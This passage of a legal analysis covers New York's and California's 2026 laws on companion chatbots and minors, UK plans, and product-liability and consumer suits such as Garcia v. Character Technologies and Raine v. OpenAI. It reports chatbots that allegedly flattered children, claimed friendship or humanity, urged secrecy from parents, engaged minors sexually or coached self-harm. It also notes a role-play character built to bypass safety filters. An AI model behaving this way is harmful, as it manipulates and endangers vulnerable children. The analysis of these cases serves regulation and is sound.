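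Ambrose's objection to borrowed remedies is a fair criticism of some of these measures. California's break reminders and suitability warning resemble rules for social media, and there is little reason to expect a warning to weaken a user's attachment to a chatbot. Ambrose most clearly rejects remedies like the GUARD Act's ban on companion chatbots for minors. The central duty in New York and California differs because it requires the chatbot to respond in a particular way when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Ambrose also recommends addressing such conversations.

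Ambrose proposes letting parents set an optional "child flag" on a device. Apps that serve age-restricted content would have to check for the flag. The state laws would work better if companion chatbots had to check too, because a provider that received the flag could hardly deny knowing that the user was a minor, and it would not need to collect an identity document. The flag would not help children whose parents never set it.

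How broadly a law should define companion chatbots depends on the legal consequences of the label. If California's definition wrongly includes a homework assistant, the provider has to add some notices and a crisis protocol, which might help someone like Leah. If a federal ban used an equally broad definition, every student under 18 would lose the assistant, including those who only wanted help with algebra. The GUARD Act's narrower focus on design and marketing makes that less likely, but it would probably leave Leah's assistant outside the ban. Her protection would then depend on the bill's disclosure rule, its criminal penalties and her state's requirements, to the extent that these survive constitutional challenges.

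## Rules on chatbot features: simulated friendship, sexual role-play and long sessions

In autumn 2026, California and New York each gained a second law on children and chatbots. Their first laws relied mainly on notices and crisis protocols. The new laws add feature rules, which govern what a chatbot is designed to do, such as claim to be human, remember a child's secrets or keep a child talking for hours.

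Rules on chatbot features can address much of the harm that a dangerous contact does, even if the law does not classify the chatbot as a contact. For example, a rule that a chatbot must not ask a child to keep secrets can apply without the adult offender that the English grooming offence requires or the second user's account that Ofcom's anti-grooming measures require.

### New York's twelve unsafe features

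Governor Kathy Hochul signed Senate Bill 9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), has a much wider scope than the state's 2025 law. It defines a "covered AI companion" as a generative AI system with a written or spoken natural language interface that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The system does not have to remember the user, ask about feelings or simulate a relationship, so the definition covers all five test products.

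The law exempts chatbots that a company offers solely for customer service, or solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts a business's internal tools. Leah's homework assistant probably fell outside the 2025 law, but it is not exempt from this one because it will also chat with her about feeling lonely at lunch.

The law lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" that a provider may not offer to minors. The table groups them.

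| Group | What the chatbot may not do |
|---|---|
| Identity | Suggest that it is a real or fictional character that is human, alive or has human emotions; deceive minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature |
| Relationship | State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them; simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general identifies by regulation |
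| Emotional engagement | Offer personal opinions or emotional appeals; flatter the user; raise the user's emotions unprompted |
| Memory | Use health or personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in any previous session |
| Isolation | Encourage secrecy about the chats, self-isolation, or not seeking help from professionals or appropriate adults |
| Dangerous material | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse; produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material |
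| Engagement | Put user engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails |

This list covers much of what Sam's companion did. The companion's promise that he would always have a friend there implies a personal relationship, and its reply about the school counsellor arguably encouraged him not to seek help.

The law calls all twelve items features, but it defines nine of them by the outputs the chatbot generates, and a feature counts if it produces such an output "at any point" in an interaction. Read literally, this means one stray sentence could be enough to show that a chatbot has an unlawful feature. A provider would answer that a "design feature" must produce such outputs more regularly than that. The courts may have to decide, because no provider can guarantee that a generative model will never produce a given kind of sentence.

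A provider may offer the listed features only after it has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a "covered minor", meaning a user whom the provider actually knows to be under 18. A provider that checks nobody's age must therefore switch the features off for everyone, even though the definition covers only users it knows to be minors. If a 15-year-old gets past a permitted check, the provider has apparently not broken the law unless it learns her age in some other way.

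Until the attorney general's rules on age checks are in force, a provider must check age using a method that reasonably guards against circumvention. It may accept a user's own statement of age only if the user says they are a minor. It must offer more than one method, including at least one that either does not rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires otherwise.

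The attorney general can seek court orders, damages and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to give up its profits from a violation and to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law does not specify whether each prohibited reply is a separate violation. It gives families no right to sue.

### California's risk assessments, audits and time limits

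Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Its short title, Adam's Law, honours Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The non-profit news organisation CalMatters reported that OpenAI supported the bill.

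The text that CalMatters (2026) reproduces keeps the definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243, the state's 2025 law. From 1 July 2027, a provider must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment covers four kinds of harm:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child;
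- highly offensive intrusions on privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

The provider must describe how it tested for each harm and take measures that reasonably reduce the risks. If it used only public tests, it must justify running no others. This requirement is useful because a company can train a model to do well on a public test without making it much safer in other conversations.

California also requires a provider that admits children to take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 listed kinds of chatbot behaviour. Many resemble New York's, including claims to be human or to have emotions, excessive flattery, and encouragement to hide use from parents. The more specific ones include simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, suggesting that the child needs to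 return frequently, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. New York appears to prohibit every suggestion of friendship, but California does not.

Because California's rule calls for "reasonable measures", a provider that trained and tested its chatbot carefully could defend itself even if the chatbot once told a child that it loved her. California had considered a stricter rule, AB 1064, in 2025. According to a California Legislature committee analysis, the bill would have prohibited offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, some of which almost any generative chatbot is capable of.

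The law also sets defaults for children. Push notifications are off, a single session lasts at most one hour, and a child can spend at most two hours a day in total on one provider's companion chatbots. Memory of earlier conversations is also off, though a provider may leave it on for 16- and 17-year-olds if it has controls to stop memory from weakening its safety measures. Only a parent can change these defaults, and they stay in place if no parent has linked an account.

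A child who reaches the two-hour limit can switch to another company's chatbot. Sam chats for an hour each evening, so he would never exceed either limit, but the memory rule might help him. At 14, he would by default have a companion chatbot that had no record of the previous evening's conversation, so it could hardly present itself as someone who already knew him.

If a provider finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent (unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm) or connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. News reports that the law always requires an alert to parents at this stage overstate the requirement. A provider that learns from a child's conversations that the child has died or seriously self-harmed must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

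Providers have until 1 January 2029 to have existing chatbots independently audited, and must repeat the audit every two years. The lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury, and the provider must send a summary to the attorney general and publish a shorter one. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption spares small firms a heavy cost, but it also covers many makers of specialised companion apps, which are more likely than homework helpers to simulate romance.

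Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over the crisis protocol, the defaults or the listed behaviour, but not over a missing risk assessment or audit. SB 243's minimum award of $1,000 does not apply to the new duties.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards users the provider knows are minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. The text sets no later date for the deletion, but most of the replacements don't start until July 2027. Children in California may therefore have fewer protections in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026.

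Newsom signed a separate bill imposing a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to CalMatters. The talking toy is the only one of the five test products for which California chose to pause sales rather than try to change the chatbot's behaviour.

### The UK's planned limits

In June 2026, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced narrower rules. It said that chatbots "whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships" would not be available to under-18s. Children could still use general-purpose chatbots, but users would have to prove they were 18 or over to use features that enable sexually explicit interaction, including sexual role-play.

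The primary purpose test is open to dispute. The department describes "romantic companion apps" as designed for adults, but its proposed ban refers to sexual relationships. An app that offers a devoted boyfriend who never discusses sex might remain open to a 13-year-old. Maya might too, if the company removed the sexual messages but kept the requests for secrecy.

In July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology added mandatory breaks for all under-18s who use chatbots. It has not yet decided the length and frequency of the breaks, and an expert panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner will advise it. It will exempt chatbots typically used in business or customer service and leave the detailed definitions to regulations. It is also considering action on chatbots that give harmful mental health advice, and could ban children from some services if other measures fail.

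These plans rely on section 70 of the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, which inserts section 214A into the Online Safety Act. Section 214A lets ministers block or restrict children's access to specified services, or to those services' "functionalities or other features", to protect children from a risk of harm. The power can cover a standalone chatbot because it isn't limited to services that let users interact with one another or search the web. The harm doesn't have to involve a crime, so the power is more useful against simulated romance than section 216A, which deals with illegal content and serious offences.

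Section 214A expressly allows limits on how long and at what times of day children can use a service, so it easily covers mandatory breaks. A British version of New York's list would be harder to bring under the section. Ministers could call simulated friendship a "feature" and require providers to keep children from it, but a provider might object that a child does not gain access to a chatbot's friendly tone. The section's examples of risky contact would not help ministers answer that objection, since they all concern "a person who is not known to the user".

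The first regulations the government has laid under the power concern social media. They would set a minimum age of 16 for accounts, according to *Childhood first* (2026), a government announcement of 7 December. EconoTimes' *UK Lays Rules That Would Raise Social Media Account Age to 16* (2026) reports that the restrictions would begin on 26 May 2027 if both Houses of Parliament approve them. The government does not appear to have laid any regulations on chatbots yet. In June it promised further regulations within 12 months.

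The social media rules could still change which chatbots children use. According to a government *Fact sheet* (2026), ministers intend to follow Australia's model, which includes Snapchat. If the final list also includes Snapchat, under-16s will lose their accounts and, with them, access to its chatbot, My AI. The rules would not stop them from downloading a separate companion app.

### How a provider could stop a chatbot from claiming to be a friend

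Suppose Leah, who is 15, types to her homework assistant, "You're the only friend I've got." A reply such as "I'll always be your friend" would break New York's rule on personal relationships. The provider has to change several parts of the product to make that reply very unlikely without making the assistant cold to a lonely girl.

| Part of the product | Change | What a regulator could examine |
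|---|---|---|
| Training | Reward kind replies that do not claim friendship, and stop rewarding replies merely because they prolong a conversation | The grading criteria and examples |
| Written instructions | Forbid claims of friendship with minors, and give this rule priority over any character's description | The instructions and a record of changes |
| Interface | Remove labels such as "best friend" and notifications that the chatbot misses the child | The screens and messages that a 15-year-old's account receives |
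| Testing | Run long conversations in which a lonely child asks for friendship | The share of conversations with at least one claim |

The model tends to respond warmly to "you're my only friend" because it learned from text written by people, who usually respond that way. If the graders in later training preferred warm answers, they strengthened the habit. The company could ask graders to compare several replies to Leah and reward one like this: "That sounds lonely. I'm a computer program, so I can't be a friend, but I can help you think of someone to sit with tomorrow."

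An instruction is quicker to change but less dependable, since the model also responds to everything the child has typed. On a character app, the instruction may also contradict the character's description. If a user has described a character named Maya as a devoted best friend who hates being left alone, the provider must rewrite the description, block minors from using the character, or train the model to follow the safety rule over the description.

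The interface can undermine both. Leah may disregard a sentence about computer programs if the assistant appears among her friends in a chat list, with a photograph of a person and a message saying it has missed her. New York's list mostly covers outputs, so placing the assistant among her friends might not break the law by itself, although the attorney general could add such a feature to the list by regulation.

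Testing has to allow for chance. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 contains a claim of friendship and that replies are independent. A child who receives 200 replies in an evening then has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing at least one such claim. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 replies with no such claim. Real replies are not independent, because the model computes each one from the conversation so far, and once it starts playing the role of a friend, it may well continue. The provider should therefore test whole conversations, repeat each one, and vary the child's wording.

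A regulator could run similar tests from accounts that pose as children. It could easily check whether a session ends after an hour, whether notifications are off, and whether the chatbot uses something personal the user said the day before. Identifying implied friendship and flattery requires judgement, so the regulator would need written examples and several graders, and would have to report how often the graders agreed. It should also count the replies that refuse to discuss loneliness at all. Otherwise, a provider could pass the test with a chatbot that avoids claiming friendship by avoiding the subject, which would also fail Leah.

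### Evidence on features, role-play and time limits

Companion products are popular with American teenagers. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites a survey by the campaign group Common Sense Media in which 72% of those aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so at least a few times a month. A far smaller share told McClain and colleagues that they used chatbots for casual conversation, probably because that survey asked about a purpose rather than a type of product. Yanes also cites a June 2026 study by the research organisation RAND, in which 19.2% of those aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

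It is less clear how many companion apps have the features that the new laws restrict. The British government calls persuasive and emotionally manipulative features "prevalent across the sector" but gives no percentage. It relies partly on investigations by campaign groups, including one by ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative into children's accounts on Character.AI. Such investigations can show that a product behaves badly with a child's account, but not how often ordinary users encounter this.

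Role-play makes several of these features riskier. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that combats child sexual abuse imagery, told the British consultation that when companion chatbots steer children towards sexual conversations, the relationship can come to resemble "established grooming patterns". The Character.AI logs that Yu and colleagues collected contain examples, but the logs came from too few young people to measure the danger.

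A fictional setting also makes safety filters harder to apply. A filter that blocks every threat would ruin a detective story, while one that allows anything said in character is easy to get around. Internet Matters found a character on Character.AI called "Filter Bypass" that openly exploited this weakness. Rules about features have an advantage here, because a request that a child hide the conversation from her parents is dangerous whether or not it is part of a story.

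The evidence on time limits comes mainly from social media. The British government ran a pilot with about 300 teenagers aged 13 to 17, assigning them to a limit of 15 minutes a day per app, no social media apps, a curfew from 9pm to 7am, or no change. Teenagers and parents reported better sleep, concentration and family life under all three restrictions, though some teenagers felt isolated or tried to get around the rules. The curfew affected friendships least. The pilot lasted only four weeks and relied on participants' own impressions, and losing a feed of videos may feel different from losing a companion that seems to care.

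California's use of defaults has better support. Ofcom tested default safety settings on a mock social media platform, and 95% of participants, who included adults and children aged 13 to 17, still had them on at the end. People may behave differently on a platform they really use. California's defaults should stay on at least as often, because a child cannot change them.

### Vague terms, lost benefits and age checks

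Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum considers several of New York's categories broadly worded or undefined. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) quotes her asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". "I'm sorry you had a bad day" might suggest human emotion, and "Great question!" might be flattery. A teenager who asks whether *Hamlet* is better than *Macbeth* is asking for something very like a personal opinion.

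The attorney general can clarify these terms by regulation, but providers had only nine weeks between the signing and the start date. LaCasse also notes this short turnaround in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The objection is strongest against the rules on opinions and flattery, and weak against the rule on secrecy, which any designer can understand. California handles flattery better by prohibiting only praise that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context". That test still requires judgement, but it plainly allows a tutor to tell a student that she has done well.

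Feature rules can also remove things that help children. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State complained that the definition in an earlier version of the New York bill covered tutoring, language-learning and accessibility tools that pose none of the dangers of companions. The final text exempts customer service bots that keep to their subject, but it exempts a language tutor only if the tutor's purpose counts as efficiency, research or technical assistance and it can discuss nothing else. If a 16-year-old asks a general chatbot to play a Parisian waiter so that she can practise ordering lunch, the chatbot has to pretend to be a fictional human to do so, which New York's first category forbids. The British government gives language practice as an example of a useful persona.

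Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) supports an earlier version of the bill and presents it as a ban on simulated companionship, including through personification. A persona is often the first step towards simulated companionship, and if the law exempted "fiction", providers would probably describe every AI boyfriend as fiction. But some personas, such as a waiter who takes an order, are not companions. The law could allow personas that a minor requests for a limited task and still prohibit intimacy, secrecy and claims of a real relationship. This would protect children almost as well and take less away from them.

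New York's memory rule has a more serious drawback. Peart and colleagues found that models respond less well to signs of distress when a user mentions them one at a time. If Sam mentions poor sleep on Monday and skipped lunches on Thursday, a chatbot barred from using Monday's message on Thursday cannot connect the two. The rule stops a companion from exploiting what he has confided, but has no exception for safety. California's rule has one because its definition of memory excludes information necessary to keep the child safe.

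The remaining objection is that adults may have to prove their age because of rules meant for children. The British government accepts that more of them will have to do so. In its consultation, 63% of those who answered the full version agreed that adults should complete age checks more often if this made children safer, though respondents were self-selected. Children also bypass age checks. In research by Internet Matters that the government cites, 32% of children admitted doing so, most commonly by giving a false birth date.

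Both American laws let a provider avoid checking every user's age. In California, it can get a user's age bracket from the operating system or app store, or give all users the children's protections. In New York, it can leave out the listed features. A general-purpose assistant would lose little by never claiming to be human or in love, but those claims are much of what a companion app sells. From January, an adult in New York who wants a romantic AI companion that remembers earlier conversations will therefore need to pass an age check.

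## Chatbots as products in liability and consumer law

The feature rules in New York and California govern what companies do from 2027, so they offer little to a family whose child has already been harmed. Such a family can turn to product liability law, which lets people claim compensation from a company whose defective product injured them. The court asks whether a defective design or inadequate warnings caused the injury, and it applies no scope test.

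### Design defects, warnings and strict liability

A product has a design defect if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous. Some American courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm at an acceptable cost. Failure to warn means the company did not adequately tell users about a danger that it knew or should have known about and that they were unlikely to notice themselves.

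Under strict liability, the injured person must prove the defect and the harm it caused, but not that the company was careless. A negligence claim requires proof of carelessness and a legal duty to take care, but it can succeed even if the chatbot is not a product, so families usually bring both claims.

Product law also recognises manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its design, such as a teddy bear with a loose eye. A lawyer suing over a single terrible chatbot reply would normally have to show instead that the design allowed such replies too easily, because every user gets replies from the same model and chance is part of how it works.

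### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The defendants had asked the court to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence. A judge takes the claimant's allegations as true at that stage, so the facts below are what the family alleged.

Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023, at age 14, when the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, sometimes romantically or sexually, and also to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. Within a few months he had withdrawn from his family and left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a real therapist, who did not know about the app and attributed his problems to social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his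 phone. He found it five days later, exchanged messages with the character he felt closest to, and died by suicide.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. She claimed strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She also sought to recover the benefit the companies had gained from Sewell's subscription and data.

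Another claim, called negligence per se, treats the breach of a protective statute as negligence. Garcia relied on a Florida statute that makes it a crime to simulate sexual activity online for a viewer under 16. Like the English grooming offence, the statute refers to "a person" who acts intentionally, which a chatbot is not. The district court let the claim continue because neither side had properly argued whether the conversations amounted to simulated sexual activity, but it did not explain who the offender would be.

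Google had not released the app, but Garcia argued that Google was liable as the maker of one of its components. She alleged that the app's underlying model was first built at Google and that Google had supplied computing services essential to the app. Judge Anne Conway accepted that these allegations, if true, could make Google liable. This matters to families because Google can pay far more compensation than a start-up can.

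In May 2025 the judge dismissed the emotional distress claim but allowed all the others to proceed. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct was not directed at Garcia herself.

The companies argued against the negligence claim that they had no special relationship with Sewell. Florida law does not normally hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide unless they had taken custody of that person, as a hospital might. The judge instead found that the companies had a duty because, by releasing the app, they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.

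The defendants also argued that Garcia could not sue over missing warnings unless she showed that she usually read warnings or used parental controls. The judge knew of no authority for this requirement. At that stage, Garcia only had to say that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known its dangers.

### Defects in the app and the ideas it expresses

Character Technologies argued that Character.AI was a service, so product liability law did not apply. Florida's strict liability rule gives only physical examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. American courts have also generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. They have rejected strict liability claims over the content of a video game and of the *Dungeons & Dragons* books.

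Judge Conway drew on a Florida case about the ride-hailing company Lyft, in which a claimant hit by a driver blamed a distracting app. The state court held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app and not from ideas in it. She applied the same distinction to Character.AI, which was a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, as opposed to "ideas or expressions within the app". The headline of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* is broader than the ruling, under which the same software can be a product for one claim but not another.

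The distinction is easier to apply to some alleged defects than to others.

Of the design choices the judge listed, the missing age check is the simplest to challenge, because a lawyer can describe it without quoting the chatbot's replies. Proving that it caused the harm is harder. Sewell was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and up, so a check on the minimum age would have let him in. Garcia would have needed to show that a proper design would have kept 14-year-olds out or given them a safer version.

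The judge also counted characters' human mannerisms as a design choice. According to Garcia, the app displayed moving dots while a character was "typing", and characters stuttered or wrote "Uhm". The dots are part of the interface. "Uhm" is part of a reply, so on a strict reading it is expression, but it hardly conveys an idea. A character's insistence that it is a real person is harder to classify because it is a statement, though a false one.

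A chatbot's harmful answer is most naturally classed as information rather than as a product. If a chatbot gives a 13-year-old girl a plan for living on 400 calories a day, the plan is information, much as it would be in a diet book. Her lawyer would therefore blame the chatbot's design, such as a missing filter or training that rewarded the model for agreeing with users. Judge Conway left room for this argument when she wrote that Sewell's harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

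That reasoning may leave the exception for ideas with very little meaning. Everything a generative model writes results from choices about its training, instructions and filters, so a lawyer could describe any bad reply as a bad design. A court could limit this by asking whether the company could have fixed the defect without choosing which ideas users may receive. Age checks and typing dots pass that test easily, but a filter for starvation diets does not quite pass because it selects by subject. A court might still regard special handling of a child in danger as an ordinary safety feature.

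### The ruling on speech

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. The district court agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. A chatbot has no free speech rights of its own because it is not a person.

The company still had to show that the characters' output was speech. It compared the characters with video games and social media, which have First Amendment protection, but the judge asked how they were alike. She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" did so. She cited an opinion in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform simply tells an AI model to remove "hateful" posts.

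Judge Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She could still have decided either way after hearing evidence.

### How the case ended

She never had to, because the parties told the court on 7 January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen it for good cause. The agreement included the founders and Google, according to Duffy, a CNN reporter, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available.

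Because the case settled, the 2025 order remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. Other courts may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death.

### Raine v. OpenAI and later cases

The next test may come from California, where the parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old after whom the state named Adam's Law, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to the complaint, OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to stop conversations about self-harm. The parents carefully present a complaint about content as one about design by pointing to an alternative that the company had already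 built.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate *Raine* with other cases against OpenAI, 12 in all. Probably not all of them are wrongful death suits, though MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) calls them that. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the request, which discussed eight cases and counted five over deaths. Two of the eight concerned minors, Adam Raine and a 17-year-old named Lacey. The adults' cases raise similar questions about design. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told users how to harm themselves.

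Coordination lets one judge manage the steps before trial, which saves effort when cases share questions of fact and law. The judge paused the cases until the court assigned a trial judge. *Case Update*, a notice from Tech Justice Law, which represents several of the families, gives the proceeding's title as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Despite the title, no judge in the proceeding appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product.

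California's courts may not follow Judge Conway. In the state's coordinated litigation over social media, a different judge held that the platforms were not products under product liability law but let young users' negligence claims continue. If the judge in the ChatGPT cases ruled the same way, the Raines could not rely on strict liability and would have to prove that OpenAI was careless. They could still use much of the same evidence about testing and safeguards.

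On 16 October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

### Eight states sue OpenAI under consumer law

State consumer protection laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices cover services as well as goods, so they can apply to a chatbot whether or not it counts as a product. A state attorney general can usually enforce them without representing a particular injured child.

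Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under these laws in their own courts on 14 October 2026. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) in the technology newsletter Platformer. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

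The allegations about children combine several kinds of harm:

- Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.
- Iowa alleges that ChatGPT coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others, and gives dangerous medical advice.
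- Iowa also accuses OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors, as Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, explains. Its petition cites earlier suits by parents, including a couple who say ChatGPT told their teenage son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe.

Arizona's allegation describes a method groomers use, and Iowa's complaint about warnings resembles a product liability claim. The states must prove that OpenAI's conduct was deceptive or unfair under their own statutes, which differ from state to state, but neither has to find an adult offender or prove that ChatGPT is a product.

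Consumer law may also cover false statements that product law might treat as mere expression, provided they misled someone. In *Garcia*, the mother alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that some posed as mental health professionals. The district court accepted that she had properly alleged deceptive conduct by the companies, because they had developed and promoted the characters. It also accepted her allegation that Sewell had believed his favourite character was real, though she had not specifically alleged that he believed the therapist was licensed.

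A diet plan is harder to challenge as deceptive because it may be dangerous without being false. A state would have to argue that giving it to a child was unfair, or that OpenAI had misled parents by calling the chatbot safe.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, reports the company's comment that no system is perfect. OpenAI also told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. These figures are relevant to how common the problem is, but they don't answer the allegations. A teenager can use a chatbot for both algebra and company, and a low average can hide a few children who talk to it for hours.

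Florida sued earlier, in June 2026, and on broader grounds. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes ten counts, covering consumer law, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. Florida's case could therefore produce a ruling on whether chatbots are products, while the eight states may win or lose without one. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, argues that "No law has an AI exemption" and reports that Florida also wants to bar OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent.

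A settlement could change ChatGPT before any court rules. Levy reports that in August 2026 Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over young people's use of Facebook and Instagram, and agreed to stronger safety measures. Those measures applied only to Meta. OpenAI has said it wants policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", which is reasonable but does not give it a legal defence.

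### EU and UK product law

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 to replace a 1985 directive, states that software is a product, whether a company supplies it on a device or over the internet. American judges are deciding that question case by case. The EU directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states had until that date to write it into national law.

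Liability does not depend on fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider reasonably foreseeable use and the particular needs of the people the product is meant for, so it would consider a four-year-old's needs when judging a talking toy. Compensation covers medically recognised damage to psychological health as well as physical injury. This could help Sam if a doctor diagnosed him with depression and he could link it to his companion chatbot, though loneliness alone would not be enough.

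The directive also makes it easier to prove a case against a company that holds all the technical records. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. In very complex cases, the court can presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely.

Even so, the American problem about ideas also arises in Europe. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that incorrect advice in a column did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured.

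A chatbot produces advice itself rather than printing what someone has written, as the newspaper did with that column. This difference weakens any comparison OpenAI might make between the column and a harmful answer. A chatbot that regularly gives children starvation diets arguably does not work safely, which is a defect in the software. The Court of Justice has not yet decided whether harmful answers can make a chatbot defective.

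The UK has no equivalent reform. Its Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 deals mainly with safety rules and defines a product as a tangible item that results from a method of production.

| | EU Product Liability Directive | UK Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Compensate people after an injury | Let ministers make safety rules for products |
| Who uses it | The injured person | Ministers, and then the authorities that enforce the rules |
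| Does it include software? | Yes, however the company supplies it | Not on its own |
| Talking toy | Covered | Ministers can regulate it |
| Chatbot app | Covered if a company supplies it commercially | Outside |

The Act covers tangible items, so British ministers could use it to make rules for a talking toy bear, probably including the software the bear needs to talk. They could not use it to regulate a phone app that runs the same model and produces the same responses for a child, because the app is not tangible and nothing is wrong with the phone itself.

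Safety rules for toys often lead to recalls, but recalling an AI companion could upset a young child who is attached to it. Knox and colleagues list "vulnerability to product sunsetting" among the harmful traits of AI companions, because people can suffer when a company withdraws one.

A British family seeking compensation would look to the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability for defective products. The Act defines products as goods or electricity, which probably excludes an app that a user downloads or opens in a browser. The family could still sue for negligence. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, announced a review of product liability, partly because of digital products and AI.

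### Objections to product status

In an objection reproduced in slides from George Mason University (2026), Character Technologies argued that it runs a service and that its characters' output consists of ideas, neither of which is a product. The objection has some merit, since a provider runs the chatbot continuously, changes it without asking the user and may charge by the month, as a service would. But unlike a human tutor, who adapts the whole service to one pupil, a chatbot's provider designs one system and distributes it to millions. The usual reasons for strict liability apply well here, because the company controls the design, knows more about its dangers than a parent can, and can spread the cost of injuries across all its customers.

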